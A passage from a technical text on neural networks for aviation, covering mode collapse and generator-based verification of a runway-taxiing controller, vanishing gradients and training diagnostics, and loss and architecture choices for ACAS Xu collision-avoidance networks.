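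The picture experiments with noise used only one pair of classes, one bag share and one noise level, and 128 examples is tiny for a camera network, so the failure rates do not apply to runway images. Keeping real images in every round still seems sound, and Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which adding new data to the old, instead of replacing it, prevented complete collapse.

### A proof over generated images

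Developers also use generators to check a finished network. A mathematical proof that a taxiing network keeps the aircraft on the runway has to cover every image the camera might deliver, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generator. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two random numbers, and produces an image for the small taxiing network described earlier. Joining the two gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which existing verification tools can handle.

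The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The two random numbers were meant to capture whatever changes as the aircraft rolls forward, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The proof then had three steps:

1. The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that the network could command, over every state in the cell and every image the generator could produce for it.
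3. From these limits and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

The result guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft also settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. Both guarantees apply only to images that the generator can produce.

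One of the team's generators shows why this condition matters. The verification tool needed a simple network, so the team trained a large GAN and then used it to train two smaller generators. One learned to copy the large GAN's images, and the team used this one. The other trained adversarially against the large GAN's discriminator and collapsed. It seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images with a dash in the middle. Such a proof might even have been easier to complete, because a smaller range of images tends to produce a smaller range of steering commands.

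To measure coverage, Katz and colleagues took each training image and searched for the closest image that each generator could produce. The distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. A generator's recall is the share of training images it can match within a chosen distance. The copying generator had clearly better recall than the collapsed one. Its worst match had an edge line at a slightly wrong angle, while the collapsed generator's worst match lacked large parts of a dash.

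Recall measured this way depends on the training images, which all came from one short stretch of runway. The team left other weather and times of day to future work. A generator that never produces a wet runway can still have perfect recall if the training images include none. The team also cut the range of the random numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the edges often gave images with visible flaws. They report that this hardly changed recall, but it does narrow the set of images that the proof covers.

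Later work first improved the calculation. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) used the same taxiing benchmark but analysed two control steps at once, so less rounding-up accumulated between steps. This shrank the region in which the aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240. The images stayed the same, and Cai and colleagues say that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

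*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a different generator, an image model with no discriminator. The model learns to reproduce each simulated frame from the aircraft's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting. Every training frame contributes to the loss, so failing to reproduce some of them increases it. The inputs also have a physical meaning, so an assessor can see which range of conditions a proof covers, which was impossible with the earlier generator's two unlabelled random numbers.

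On taxiing frames kept out of training, the smallest version of the new model, with 50,000 parameters, had a typical pixel error of 0.037, and the largest had an error of 0.032. Katz and colleagues' small and large GANs, with 232,000 and 2.76 million parameters, both had errors of 0.041. These averages measure how faithful the images are but don't identify missing conditions. A model with an error of 0.03 on 95% of frames and 0.08 on the other 5% would still have an overall error of about 0.034, lower than that of either GAN.

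Averaging could also return if something that varies between frames, such as tyre marks, is not among the recorded quantities, because a model trained to match each frame will tend to produce a compromise between them. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested only on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the model to a real camera. For taxiing, they compared only image quality, and their new proofs concern a car's emergency braking system.

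An analysis can also leave out the image generator. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides TaxiNet's position estimates into a few discrete states and models the aircraft as a Markov chain, with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. This avoids collapse in a generator, but such probabilities depend on the images used to estimate them, so the analysis omits any condition missing from those images.

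### Measuring what is missing

Work on generated flight paths has the same measurement problem. *Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE* (2025) uses two scores borrowed from image generation. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the average features of real and generated flights and how those features vary together. The Inception Score runs a classifier over the generated flights and is high if each flight clearly belongs to one class and the flights together cover many classes. According to the paper, the Fréchet Inception Distance may miss rare events and the Inception Score may underrepresent less frequent patterns. The Inception Score also depends on the classifier. If the classifier has no class for aborted landings, the score cannot show that they are missing.

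*Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025), which generates landing trajectories, concludes that no single measure is enough. To judge diversity, it projects real and generated flights onto a low-dimensional plot and compares how far they spread. The plot could reveal that a large group is missing, but it might not reveal the absence of three unusual approaches among a thousand. The paper's metrics also use only latitude and longitude, so two approaches over the same ground track would count as identical even if one were dangerously steep.

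Coverage is a more direct measure. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) lists it among the common checks on diversity, and *Camera Trajectory Generation* (2025) gives the formula:

Coverage = (1/N) × (number of real samples with at least one generated sample in their neighbourhood)

N is the number of real samples, and a sample's neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest real neighbour. If the generator in the runway example covers every clear image but no wet ones, its coverage is 0.95, which looks good. Coverage calculated separately for each condition is 1 for clear and 0 for wet.

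Even the separate figure can mislead when there are very few real examples, so it is least reliable for the rarest conditions. With k = 5 and only four wet images, the fifth-nearest neighbour of a wet image must be a clear one. The wet image's neighbourhood then reaches into the clear images, and a generated clear image may fall inside it and count as covering the wet one.

### Remedies and their limits

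One approach is to add a term to the generator's loss that rewards variety. This is one of the two meanings of "diverse losses". A typical version feeds the generator two different lists of random numbers and penalises it if the resulting images are too similar. This can stop the generator from producing almost the same image every time. But the term does not specify what should vary, so the generator can satisfy it by varying the clouds while the runway is always dry. If developers give the term too much weight, the generator may produce images that vary in ways no camera would record.

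Minibatch discrimination instead gives the discriminator information about how similar the images in a batch are to one another, so it can easily recognise a batch of near-copies as fake. This works when nearly every real batch contains the condition that the generator omits. With batches of 256, the size that Katz and colleagues used, practically every real batch would contain a wet runway if 5% of the real images showed one. If a condition occurs only once in 1,000 images, 77% of real batches also lack it, so its absence is weak evidence that a batch is fake.

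The Wasserstein loss replaces JS with the share of images that have to change, multiplied by how far they have to change. In the runway example, the collapsed generator's loss is 5% of the distance between a clear and a wet image. If it turns the right 5% of its images into something halfway between the two, the loss falls by half, whereas under JS an unconvincing attempt made the score worse. The generator can therefore recover the missing condition gradually. But the loss from missing a condition is still proportional to how common that condition is, so at one image in 1,000 it is 50 times smaller than at 5%.

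The Wasserstein loss requires a discriminator whose output cannot change too steeply from one image to the next. Katz and colleagues used a normalisation method that limits this steepness, but with the ordinary GAN loss. Their small generator still collapsed, possibly in part because of its simpler architecture. Their large generator, trained with the same discriminator design, showed no sign of collapse.

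Diffusion models avoid the contest between two networks. Developers add noise to real images and train a network to remove it, then generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Each wet image in the training data contributes directly to the loss, so ignoring wet runways raises the loss. The increase may still be small for a rare condition. In the earlier table, KL drops from infinity to 0.15 when the generator produces just one wet image in 1,000, a fiftieth of the correct share.

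Diffusion models don't solve the problem of repeated training either. In one of the two-dimensional experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the rare points made up 5% of the data and lay far from the common ones, and 40 of the 128 examples in each round were fresh. With noise added, the diffusion models and the GAN each lost more than half of the rare core in over 98% of runs. Diffusion models would also be awkward for proofs like the taxiing one, because a verification tool would have to follow every step of producing a sample, and the diffusion model in the main experiment took 100 steps.

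None of these methods shows whether the data actually includes wet runways. The developer can check by counting examples of each condition listed in the operational design domain, and should also count combinations of conditions. The method for producing simulated flights in *CosFly* (2026) picks at random from 15 weather settings and 4 times of day. In 100 flights, each weather setting is expected to appear about 6.7 times and each time of day 25 times, but *CosFly* stresses that these counts are not guaranteed.

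The 60 combinations of weather and time of day are much less well covered. If the two settings are drawn independently, each combination has a 19% chance of never appearing in 100 flights, so about 11 of the 60 will probably be missing, even though the totals for each setting look adequate. A fixed quota for each combination removes this problem for rendered images, but it requires more images with every condition added. Including ten airports, for example, would turn 60 combinations into 600.

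A quota for a learned generator's images guarantees only their labels. A generator asked for 500 wet runways may return 500 dry ones, or 500 images of the same puddle, so somebody has to check the images, ideally against real photographs of wet runways. The comparison requires at least a few photographs that the generator never trained on.

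## Vanishing and exploding gradients

Each weight update during training uses a gradient that is multiplied by another factor at every layer it passes back through, as the worked example with two weights showed. In a deep network, these factors can make the gradient in the first layers almost zero or far too large.

### One factor per layer

Let z_l be the weighted sums in layer l, and let δ_l be the rate at which the loss changes with those sums. The backward pass calculates each δ from the one after it, using a formula that *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* gives as

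δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ φ′(z_l)

W_{l+1} holds the weights leading to the next layer, and the ᵀ means that the calculation runs through them backwards. φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient for a layer's weights is its δ times its inputs. If every layer has a single unit, working back from the output layer L to the first layer gives

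δ_1 = δ_L × [w_L φ′(z_{L−1})] × … × [w_2 φ′(z_1)]

Each later layer multiplies the gradient by a weight times the slope of its activation function. The sigmoid, an older activation function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 0.25. With weights of 1, ten sigmoid layers at this maximum slope multiply the gradient by 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.00000095. Weights of 4 would cancel the shrinkage at the steepest point, but larger weights also tend to produce larger sums, where the sigmoid is nearly flat.

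ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so a signal that gets through shrinks or grows only because of the weights. The weights alone can still do a lot of damage in a deep network:

| Factor per layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 117 | 14,000 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 640 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

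The collision network, with five hidden layers, belongs in the first column, and the 100-layer taxiing network belongs in the last. Real layers have many units, so the gradient is a sum over many paths, but the same compounding occurs.

### Why recurrent networks are most exposed

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. This suits flight trajectories and estimates of remaining engine life based on past sensor readings. During training, the gradient passes back through every time step, and each step multiplies it by another factor.

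In an ordinary network, each layer has its own weights, so a factor of 1.2 in one layer can partly offset 0.8 in another. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so a factor slightly above or below 1 tends to repeat. The sequences are also long. A ten-minute approach with one position per second has 600 time steps, while the table's 50-layer column corresponds to only 50. Over 600 steps, even a factor of 0.99 leaves only 0.002 of the gradient.

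Vanishing gradients limit how much a network can learn from older data. If the best sign of engine wear is a slow temperature rise that began 300 flights ago, the gradient from those early readings is so small that the network learns almost entirely from the most recent flights.

### Loud failures and quiet ones

Exploding gradients are usually obvious during training, so developers are unlikely to freeze a network that has them. The largest number in the common 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a value that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step exceeds it after 219 steps. The software then stores infinity, later calculations produce undefined values, and the loss becomes meaningless. In milder cases, the loss rises instead of falling.

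Vanishing gradients can leave a network that seems to work. The last layers still train, but on the output of early layers whose weights remain close to their random starting values. A runway-detection network in this state could fit many of its training images using rough patterns of light and dark, without learning to detect the edges of painted lines. The loss falls for a while and then levels off, and the developer may conclude that the task is hard or that the network needs more data.

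A single ReLU unit can also stop learning. In the earlier example, the input was 1, the weights were 2 and 0.5, and the output was 1. If the correct answer were −3, for an aircraft three metres left of the centreline, the gradient for the first weight would be 2 × (1 + 3) × 0.5 × 1 = 4. A learning rate of 0.05 would lower the weight to 1.8, and training would continue, but a rate of 0.6 would lower it to −0.4. If the input is pixel brightness, which is never negative, the unit's sum could then never be positive, so the unit would output zero for every image. Its slope would also be zero, so its weight would get no further updates.

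A ReLU unit is called dead when it outputs zero for every training input. A high learning rate or a large negative bias can cause this. A dead unit in a later layer may recover if updates to earlier layers change its inputs, but one in the first hidden layer cannot, because its inputs come straight from the data. Leaky ReLU avoids the problem by multiplying negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. A few dead units only waste capacity, but if every unit in a layer is dead, the network's output no longer depends on its input.

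### Collapse in deep, narrow networks

Gradients can vanish before the first update. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) describes a ten-layer ReLU network, with two units per layer, trained to reproduce |x|. Two layers are enough to do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but in about 90% of runs the ten-layer network ended up giving the same output for every x. Neither the choice among three standard ways of setting the starting weights nor the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) made a difference.

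The network gives the same output for every input because all the units in one layer output zero. No gradient passes back through that layer, so only the layers after it can train, and they can only learn the constant that minimizes the loss. That constant is the mean of the correct answers for squared error and the median for absolute error, so changing the loss only changes which constant the network outputs.

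The odds depend on width. If starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, each unit has a one in two chance of outputting zero for a given input, and all N units in a layer do so with probability (1/2)^N. Over H hidden layers, the probability that the signal dies somewhere is

1 − (1 − (1/2)^N)^H

This is an upper limit on the chance of a full collapse at the start, because a full collapse requires the signal to die for every input. The smaller taxiing network has 32 hidden units, and the formula gives very different limits for different ways of arranging that number:

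| Arrangement of 32 hidden units | Upper limit on the chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 2 layers of 16 | 0.003% |
| 4 layers of 8 | 1.6% |
| 8 layers of 4 | 40% |
| 16 layers of 2 | 99% |

Small networks suit the limited memory of avionics, but they need not be narrow. HorizontalCAS has five layers of 25 units, so its limit is about one in 7 million. With 10 units per layer, a network would need about 26 hidden layers to use as many weights, and its limit would still be only 2.5%. The danger is mostly in networks with fewer than about eight units per layer, which a developer might reach by shrinking every layer and adding depth to compensate. The formula covers only the starting weights, so it does not include units that die during training.

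A full collapse is easy to catch. If the training images were taken evenly on both sides of the centreline, a collapsed taxiing network always outputs a position on the centreline, and two test images are enough to expose it. Lu and colleagues also found a less common partial collapse, in which the network was right over part of the input range and constant over the rest. This would be harder to notice. A collision-avoidance network could give the same advice throughout one group of encounters, correct advice in most others, and still have good average accuracy. Their test functions had only one or two inputs, so it is unclear how often partial collapse would occur in a network that processes camera images.

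### Setting the starting weights

Most remedies try to keep the factors close to 1. The cheapest is to choose the right spread for the random starting weights. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so the variance of its sum is n times the variance of the weights times the mean square of the inputs. ReLU then sets half of the sums to zero, which halves the mean square. The signal keeps its size if

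n × Var(w) / 2 = 1, so Var(w) = 2/n

For a layer with 25 inputs, this is a variance of 0.08. A variance of 1/n, an older rule for sigmoid layers, would halve the mean square at every ReLU layer, reducing it to about a thousandth of its original value after ten layers. A variance of 1 would multiply it by 12.5 per layer, or about 300,000 over five layers. The same reasoning applies to the backward pass, with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs.

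The rule sets the variance of the weights only at the start, and training can change it afterwards. It also keeps the signal steady only on average. Some of the networks that collapsed in 90% of runs had exactly this variance, so a developer cannot rule out a collapse by checking the starting weights.

### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales the signals throughout training. Batch normalisation takes one unit's values across all the examples in a batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

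x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The unit then passes on αx̂ + β, where training adjusts α and β like any other weights. In the narrow networks that Lu and colleagues tested, the collapse was prevented by batch normalisation and by SELU, an activation function that doesn't set negative sums to zero. It was not prevented by dropout, which switches off random units during training, or by weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the signals.

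In flight there is no batch, because the camera delivers one image at a time. The network therefore uses a stored mean and variance, which the training program accumulates. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* reports that developers commonly forget to keep these stored values up to date. If a unit's values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, normalization turns a value of 14 into 2. But if the stored mean and variance were never updated from their starting points of 0 and 1, the 14 stays 14 in flight, and the next layer receives a signal seven times too large. The training loss still looks normal, because training never uses the stored values.

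Developers can catch this by running the network in both modes on the same images. The same paper's tool, TheDeepChecker, raises an alarm by default when the loss differs by more than 50% between the modes. An aircraft developer would probably want a much tighter limit.

Layer normalisation uses the same formula but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single example. It works identically in training and in use. However, it removes the signal's overall strength. If a failing camera made every value in a layer ten times smaller, the normalised values would hardly change, and later layers would receive no sign of the fault. Layer normalisation is also useless in very narrow layers, since with two units the normalised values are always about +1 and −1.

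### Shortcuts and gates

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Detorakis (2024), in *Practical Aspects on Solving Differential Equations Using Deep Learning*, writes the block as

y = Φ(x) + W_s x

where Φ stands for the layers inside the block, and W_s leaves x unchanged if the input and output have the same size. In the simplest case, each block's factor in the gradient is 1 + Φ′ instead of Φ′. If Φ′ is 0.1, ten plain blocks shrink the gradient to a ten-billionth, while ten residual blocks multiply it by 2.6. Explosion remains possible, because a Φ′ of 0.5 brings back the factor of 1.5. The shortcut can also hide blocks that have learned nothing, since they pass their input straight on. A network with 100 documented layers might then do its work with 40.

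Gates do something similar for recurrent networks. A gated recurrent unit updates its state h by

h_t = (1 − g_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + g_t ⊙ c_t

where c_t is a proposed new state and g_t, the gate, holds numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. Along the direct path from one state to the next, the factor is 1 − g_t. With the gate at 0.01, 61% of the gradient survives 50 steps, compared with 0.5% for a factor of 0.9.

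Detorakis describes a related design, the long short-term memory network, as avoiding the vanishing gradient. Its forget gate multiplies the stored state at every step, so the gradient along the direct path is also multiplied by the gate's value and survives only if that value stays close to 1. To keep about half the gradient over the 600 steps of an approach, the forget gate would have to average about 0.999. In the gated recurrent unit above, g_t would have to average about 0.001. Very little new information would then enter the state, so a trajectory network could keep using an old wind estimate after the wind had changed. If the wind is steady in most of the training flights, this error will barely raise the average loss.

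### Gradient clipping

Clipping sets a limit c on the length, or norm, of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

If a gradient's norm is 40 and the limit is 1, clipping by norm divides every component by 40. For example, (24, 32) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction. Clipping each component separately would give (1, 1), which changes the direction. Neither method helps with vanishing gradients.

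Clipping can hide bad data. If a missing decimal point turns a taxiing label of 5.0 metres into 50 and the network correctly outputs 5, the error is 45 metres, and the image's gradient is about 45 times as large as it would be for an error of 1 metre. Without clipping, the update might change the weights so much that the loss would stay high for many batches and somebody would investigate. Clipping shortens the update to a normal length, but its direction still comes mostly from the wrong label. Over an epoch of 1,000 batches of 64 images, the mistake adds only about 0.03 to the average squared error. Developers should therefore log the gradient norm before clipping and look at the images in the batches whose gradients were clipped the most.

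### What to log

The default settings of TheDeepChecker are a reasonable starting point for a training log. For each layer, the developer records four quantities:

| Quantity | Alarm condition |
|---|---|
| Average size of the gradient, before clipping | Doubles or halves at every step for three to five steps |
| Average change in the weights, divided by their average size | Below 0.0001 or above 0.1 |
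| Share of dead ReLU units | More than half the layer |
| Standard deviation of the unit outputs | Clearly outside the range from 0.5 to 2 |

Any infinite or undefined value triggers an alarm for the whole network, as does a loss that changes direction in more than half of the steps.

These rules can miss faults and raise false alarms. The gradient alarm responds only to change, so it misses a gradient that was a millionth of its proper size from the first step. The weight-change alarm should catch that fault, but not always with Adam. This popular optimiser divides each gradient by its own recent size, which turns tiny gradients into updates of normal size. Comparing the raw gradient in the first layer with that in the last reveals the fault with or without Adam. The test for dead units can raise false alarms because it counts a unit as dead if 95% of its recent outputs are practically zero.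 A unit that responds only to wet runways, which appear in 3% of the images, would trigger it. A developer should therefore check a unit's outputs over the whole training set before treating it as dead.

A full procedure could go as follows:

1. Before training, check the variance of the starting weights and confirm that the network can fit one small batch almost perfectly.
2. During training, log the quantities in the table, along with how often clipping occurs and on which batches.
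3. After training, switch the network to the mode it will use in flight and feed it images one at a time. The results should match those from batches.
4. Compare its error with that of always giving the average answer, separately for each condition in the operational design domain. If the two are close in any one condition, suspect a partial collapse.
5. Repeat the training from different random starting weights.

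The last step requires more runs than developers might expect. If one run in ten collapses, three runs have a 27% chance of including a collapse, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. For a large camera network, that many runs may cost too much. The repeated runs show how reliable the training procedure is, while the fourth step tests the one network that the aircraft will carry.

Even a complete log may not reveal a fault in the training program. *TTrace* (2025), a paper on training across several processors, gives an example in which a hidden bug left the loss and gradient curves close to those of the correct program for many steps.

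### Automated checkers

Several tools monitor the log automatically, and some try to repair the problems they find. AutoTrainer checks for five symptoms: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dead ReLU units, an oscillating loss and slow convergence. When it detects one, it tries built-in repairs in turn, such as adding batch normalisation or gradient clipping, and continues training from the current weights.

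Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing DNN Architecture*, tested AutoTrainer on faulty models, some with developers' real mistakes and others with deliberately inserted ones. They compared it with two automatic methods for tuning a network's settings and with a random search of those settings. Random search did significantly better than AutoTrainer. None of the methods worked well on the larger models, and extra computing time did not help AutoTrainer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoTrainer because the test set included kinds of fault it has no repair for. Still, a developer who finds vanishing gradients should not assume that a standard repair will fix the network.

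Vanishing gradients may also be less common in practice than in research test sets. In *DeepDiagnosis* (2021), which describes another such tool, they account for 1 of the 35 symptoms found in faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, but 31 of the 138 found in faulty programs built around four standard data sets. The sample is small, and people may be more likely to post questions about faults they have noticed.

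The most recent test covers a wider range of faults. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, presents a library that runs 18 checks on a single batch before training starts, typically in about a second. He inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into working models, including starting weights ten times too large and a layer cut off from the gradient. For the main comparison, he froze the tool and ran it on 191 models from families it had never been tuned on:

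| Method | Inserted bugs detected | Healthy models that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Training monitor in the style of AutoTrainer | 48% | 13% |
| Fitting one batch | 22% | 0% |

Gwardys wrote the training monitor himself and chose its thresholds, so a better-tuned version might score higher. The low score for the test of fitting one batch is more informative, because it is the test most commonly recommended to developers. It misses many of the bugs because the loss still falls normally when they are present.

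One check also found a bug in GCViT, a published image network whose output for one image depended on the other images in the batch. If a developer tested such a network in batches on the ground, its outputs would differ slightly from those on the aircraft, which processes one image at a time.

The detection rate applies only to the kinds of bug that Gwardys inserted. He also examined two collections of real errors and judged that a check before training could catch only 3 of 28 in one and 3 of 18 in the other. The others included faults in data handling and in the software that runs the training, which a check on a model and one batch cannot reveal. TrainCheck, a tool that compares a training run with records of correct ones, detected 18 of 20 such errors, but it requires a correct run to compare with, which the first developer of a new aircraft network may not have.

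### Sudden collapse during training

A network can also train well for a long time and then fail abruptly. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (January 2026), Zhang, Yao and colleagues deliberately disturbed training runs to see which would recover. In a simulated running task, they briefly raised the learning rate in three reinforcement learning methods that had been performing about equally well. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 carried on. Good performance before the disturbance therefore did not indicate how fragile the training was.

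They ran similar tests on GPT-2 language models with 124 to 774 million parameters. Immediately after a disturbance, the gradients from different batches stopped pointing in similar directions, regardless of the type of disturbance or the size of the model. They argue that no single measurement reliably shows that a run is close to collapse, so they combined several into one summary measure, which drifted away from normal before performance dropped.

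That summary can't yet serve as a warning system, because the team identified the drift only by looking back at finished runs and they don't claim that it can predict a collapse. Their main table also gives little evidence that it can. Reversing the gradients produced by far the largest drift, but it has a recovery time of 113 steps, which by their definition means that performance returned to normal.

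For an aircraft developer, this fragility matters most when a network has to be retrained, for example after correcting labels. The first run may have succeeded partly by luck, and the second can fail with the same settings. The developer can save the weights regularly during training and go back to a point before the failure, but should log each restart and the reason for it. Otherwise, an assessor who sees only the final loss curve cannot tell that training failed along the way.

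## Choosing the loss, the activation function and the architecture

A developer chooses the loss, the activation function, and the number and width of the layers before the final training run. Training adjusts the weights but does not change these choices. The collision network is well suited to comparing them because developers can check it against the whole table and count the mistakes each choice causes.

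### A loss that protects the advisory

A small error in the collision network's scores does no harm unless it changes which advisory ranks first, but squared error doesn't take the ranking into account. Suppose the table scores strong left at 10.0 and weak left at 9.8. A network that outputs 9.8 and 10.0 gives the wrong advisory, while one that outputs 10.2 and 9.6 gives the right one. Both networks have the same squared error because every score is off by 0.2.

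The usual loss for choosing among categories is cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. Training with cross-entropy preserves the best advisory but discards the scores, which ACAS Xu needs. Because its sensors are imprecise, ACAS Xu calculates scores for several possible states of the encounter and weights them by probability. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each.

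Julian and colleagues therefore kept squared error but multiplied it wherever an error could change the advisory. In the version that Julian and Kochenderfer used for HorizontalCAS, the loss for each score depends on its error e, which is the network's score minus the table's:

- 160 (e² + |e|) if the score of the best advisory is too low
- 40 (e² + |e|) if the score of any other advisory is too high
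- e² in all other cases

The first factor is four times the second because there are four other advisories for each best one. In the example, the loss is 48 for the network with the wrong advisory and 0.08 for the other network, a 600-fold difference.

In a direct comparison, the network of Julian and colleagues reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories with the asymmetric loss, up from 72–74% with plain squared error.

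The |e| term was added later and makes this a combination of two losses, which is the second meaning of "diverse losses". It is meant to keep the gradient large when the error is small. At an error of 0.01, the slope of e² is 0.02, while the slope of |e| is 1. This should help where two scores are almost equal, but Julian and Kochenderfer did not report training without the term. Their networks agreed with the table 97.9% of the time for horizontal advisories and 94.9% for vertical ones, but these figures don't show how much the term contributed. Bello and colleagues list ensembles of loss functions among the ways to improve performance on new data, but don't test them.

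The large factors also increase the gradients. If the best advisory's score is too low by 1, the slope of the loss is 480, compared with 2 for squared error. Julian and Kochenderfer trained with Adam, which divides out much of this difference, but a simpler optimiser would need a far lower learning rate.

### What the asymmetric loss made worse

Training with the asymmetric loss tends to push the best score up and the others down, which widens the gap between them. The wider gap caused a problem that did not appear in the agreement figures. Designers tune ACAS Xu with "online costs", which the system adds to the scores in flight. One of these costs lowers the scores of weaker advisories after a strong turn, so that the system does not end the turn too early. The costs changed the table's advice as intended but hardly changed the network's, because they were too small to close its wider gaps.

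Julian and colleagues solved this by applying the online costs before deciding which advisory counted as best in the loss. The table also subtracts up to 15 points from "clear of conflict" while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, which creates a sudden jump in the scores that a network with continuous outputs fits poorly. The team had already fixed this by removing the penalty from the training data and applying it to the network's output with ordinary code.

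Each version was tested in 10 million simulated encounters. A reversal is a switch between left and right, and a split alert is an alert interrupted by a premature "clear of conflict".

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| Networks with asymmetric loss | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
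| Penalty also removed from the data | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Online costs also included in the loss | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first networks had 25% more near collisions than the table, even though their loss was designed to preserve the table's advice. The final network had 21 fewer near collisions than the table, but that difference could easily be chance, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. The final network also reversed direction about 16% more often than the table. A developer who changes the loss should therefore test the complete system, including any adjustments to the network's output.

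### The memory limit and the safety net

Even the best of these networks gives some wrong advisories. A safety net corrects them with a small stored table. After training, the developer runs the network on every grid point and stores each point where its advisory is wrong, together with the correct advisory. In flight, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

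In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published the most systematic test of this idea. They estimate that embedding ACAS Xu, with its table of over 2 GB, requires at least 4 GiB of memory, while the latest versions of GE's flight management computer have 512 MB. A more accurate network leaves fewer errors to store but may itself be larger, so they looked for the design with the smallest combined size of network and stored errors.

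*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier safety net, had tested only a few designs, all with ReLU. Two of its networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. According to Christensen and colleagues, those networks took up 122 MB and 218 MB, and the stored entries only 162 kB and 39 kB. The network sizes look wrong, because even ten layers of 50 units, the width of the smaller design, hold fewer than 25,000 weights, or about 0.1 MB.

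### The DLR sweep

Christensen and colleagues used HorizontalCAS, with its 40 networks, and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS, which has nine advisories and nine networks. They varied four things:

- **Activation function:** ReLU, LeakyReLU or GELU. GELU multiplies each sum by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, which gives a smooth curve instead of ReLU's sharp corner.
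- **Depth:** 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers.
- **Width:** 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 units per layer.
- **Output encoding:** all the scores, trained with squared error, or a "one-hot" list with 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the rest, trained with cross-entropy.

Each of the resulting 120 designs was trained five times for every network, for up to 10,000 epochs. A run stopped after 1,000 epochs without improvement.

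Three to five hidden layers worked best, and seven were worse. Beyond 50 to 100 units per layer, the typical result stopped improving and the five runs differed more. ReLU generally left the fewest errors to store, although ReLU units can die during training and other research had favoured LeakyReLU. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU's sharp corner suits the table's sudden changes of advisory, but they did not test this. ReLU also has a practical advantage, since some tools for proving properties of collision-avoidance networks, such as Reluplex, were built for it.

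One-hot encoding had the largest effect. In smaller networks, it reduced the share of points in the stored table by at least a factor of ten. But Christensen and colleagues say they compared it with networks trained on the scores using squared error, a loss already known to preserve advisories poorly. They describe this as following previous research, but Julian and Kochenderfer used the asymmetric loss, and one-hot encoding might have a much smaller lead over that. The 2021 study had found that training on scores worked better than one-hot encoding, though it tested one-hot encoding on only one architecture.

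One-hot encoding also removes the scores that ACAS Xu uses to handle uncertain positions and multiple intruders. Christensen and colleagues argue that losing the scores makes no difference at the grid points, because the system issues only the best advisory. Their argument holds for a single intruder whose position is known exactly.

### How much memory it saves

The final systems use ReLU and one-hot encoding, with 100 units per layer. For each network, the team kept the best of the five runs.

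| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 | 5 |
| Average share of grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

Both fit in 512 MB. Looking up an advisory takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one per second.

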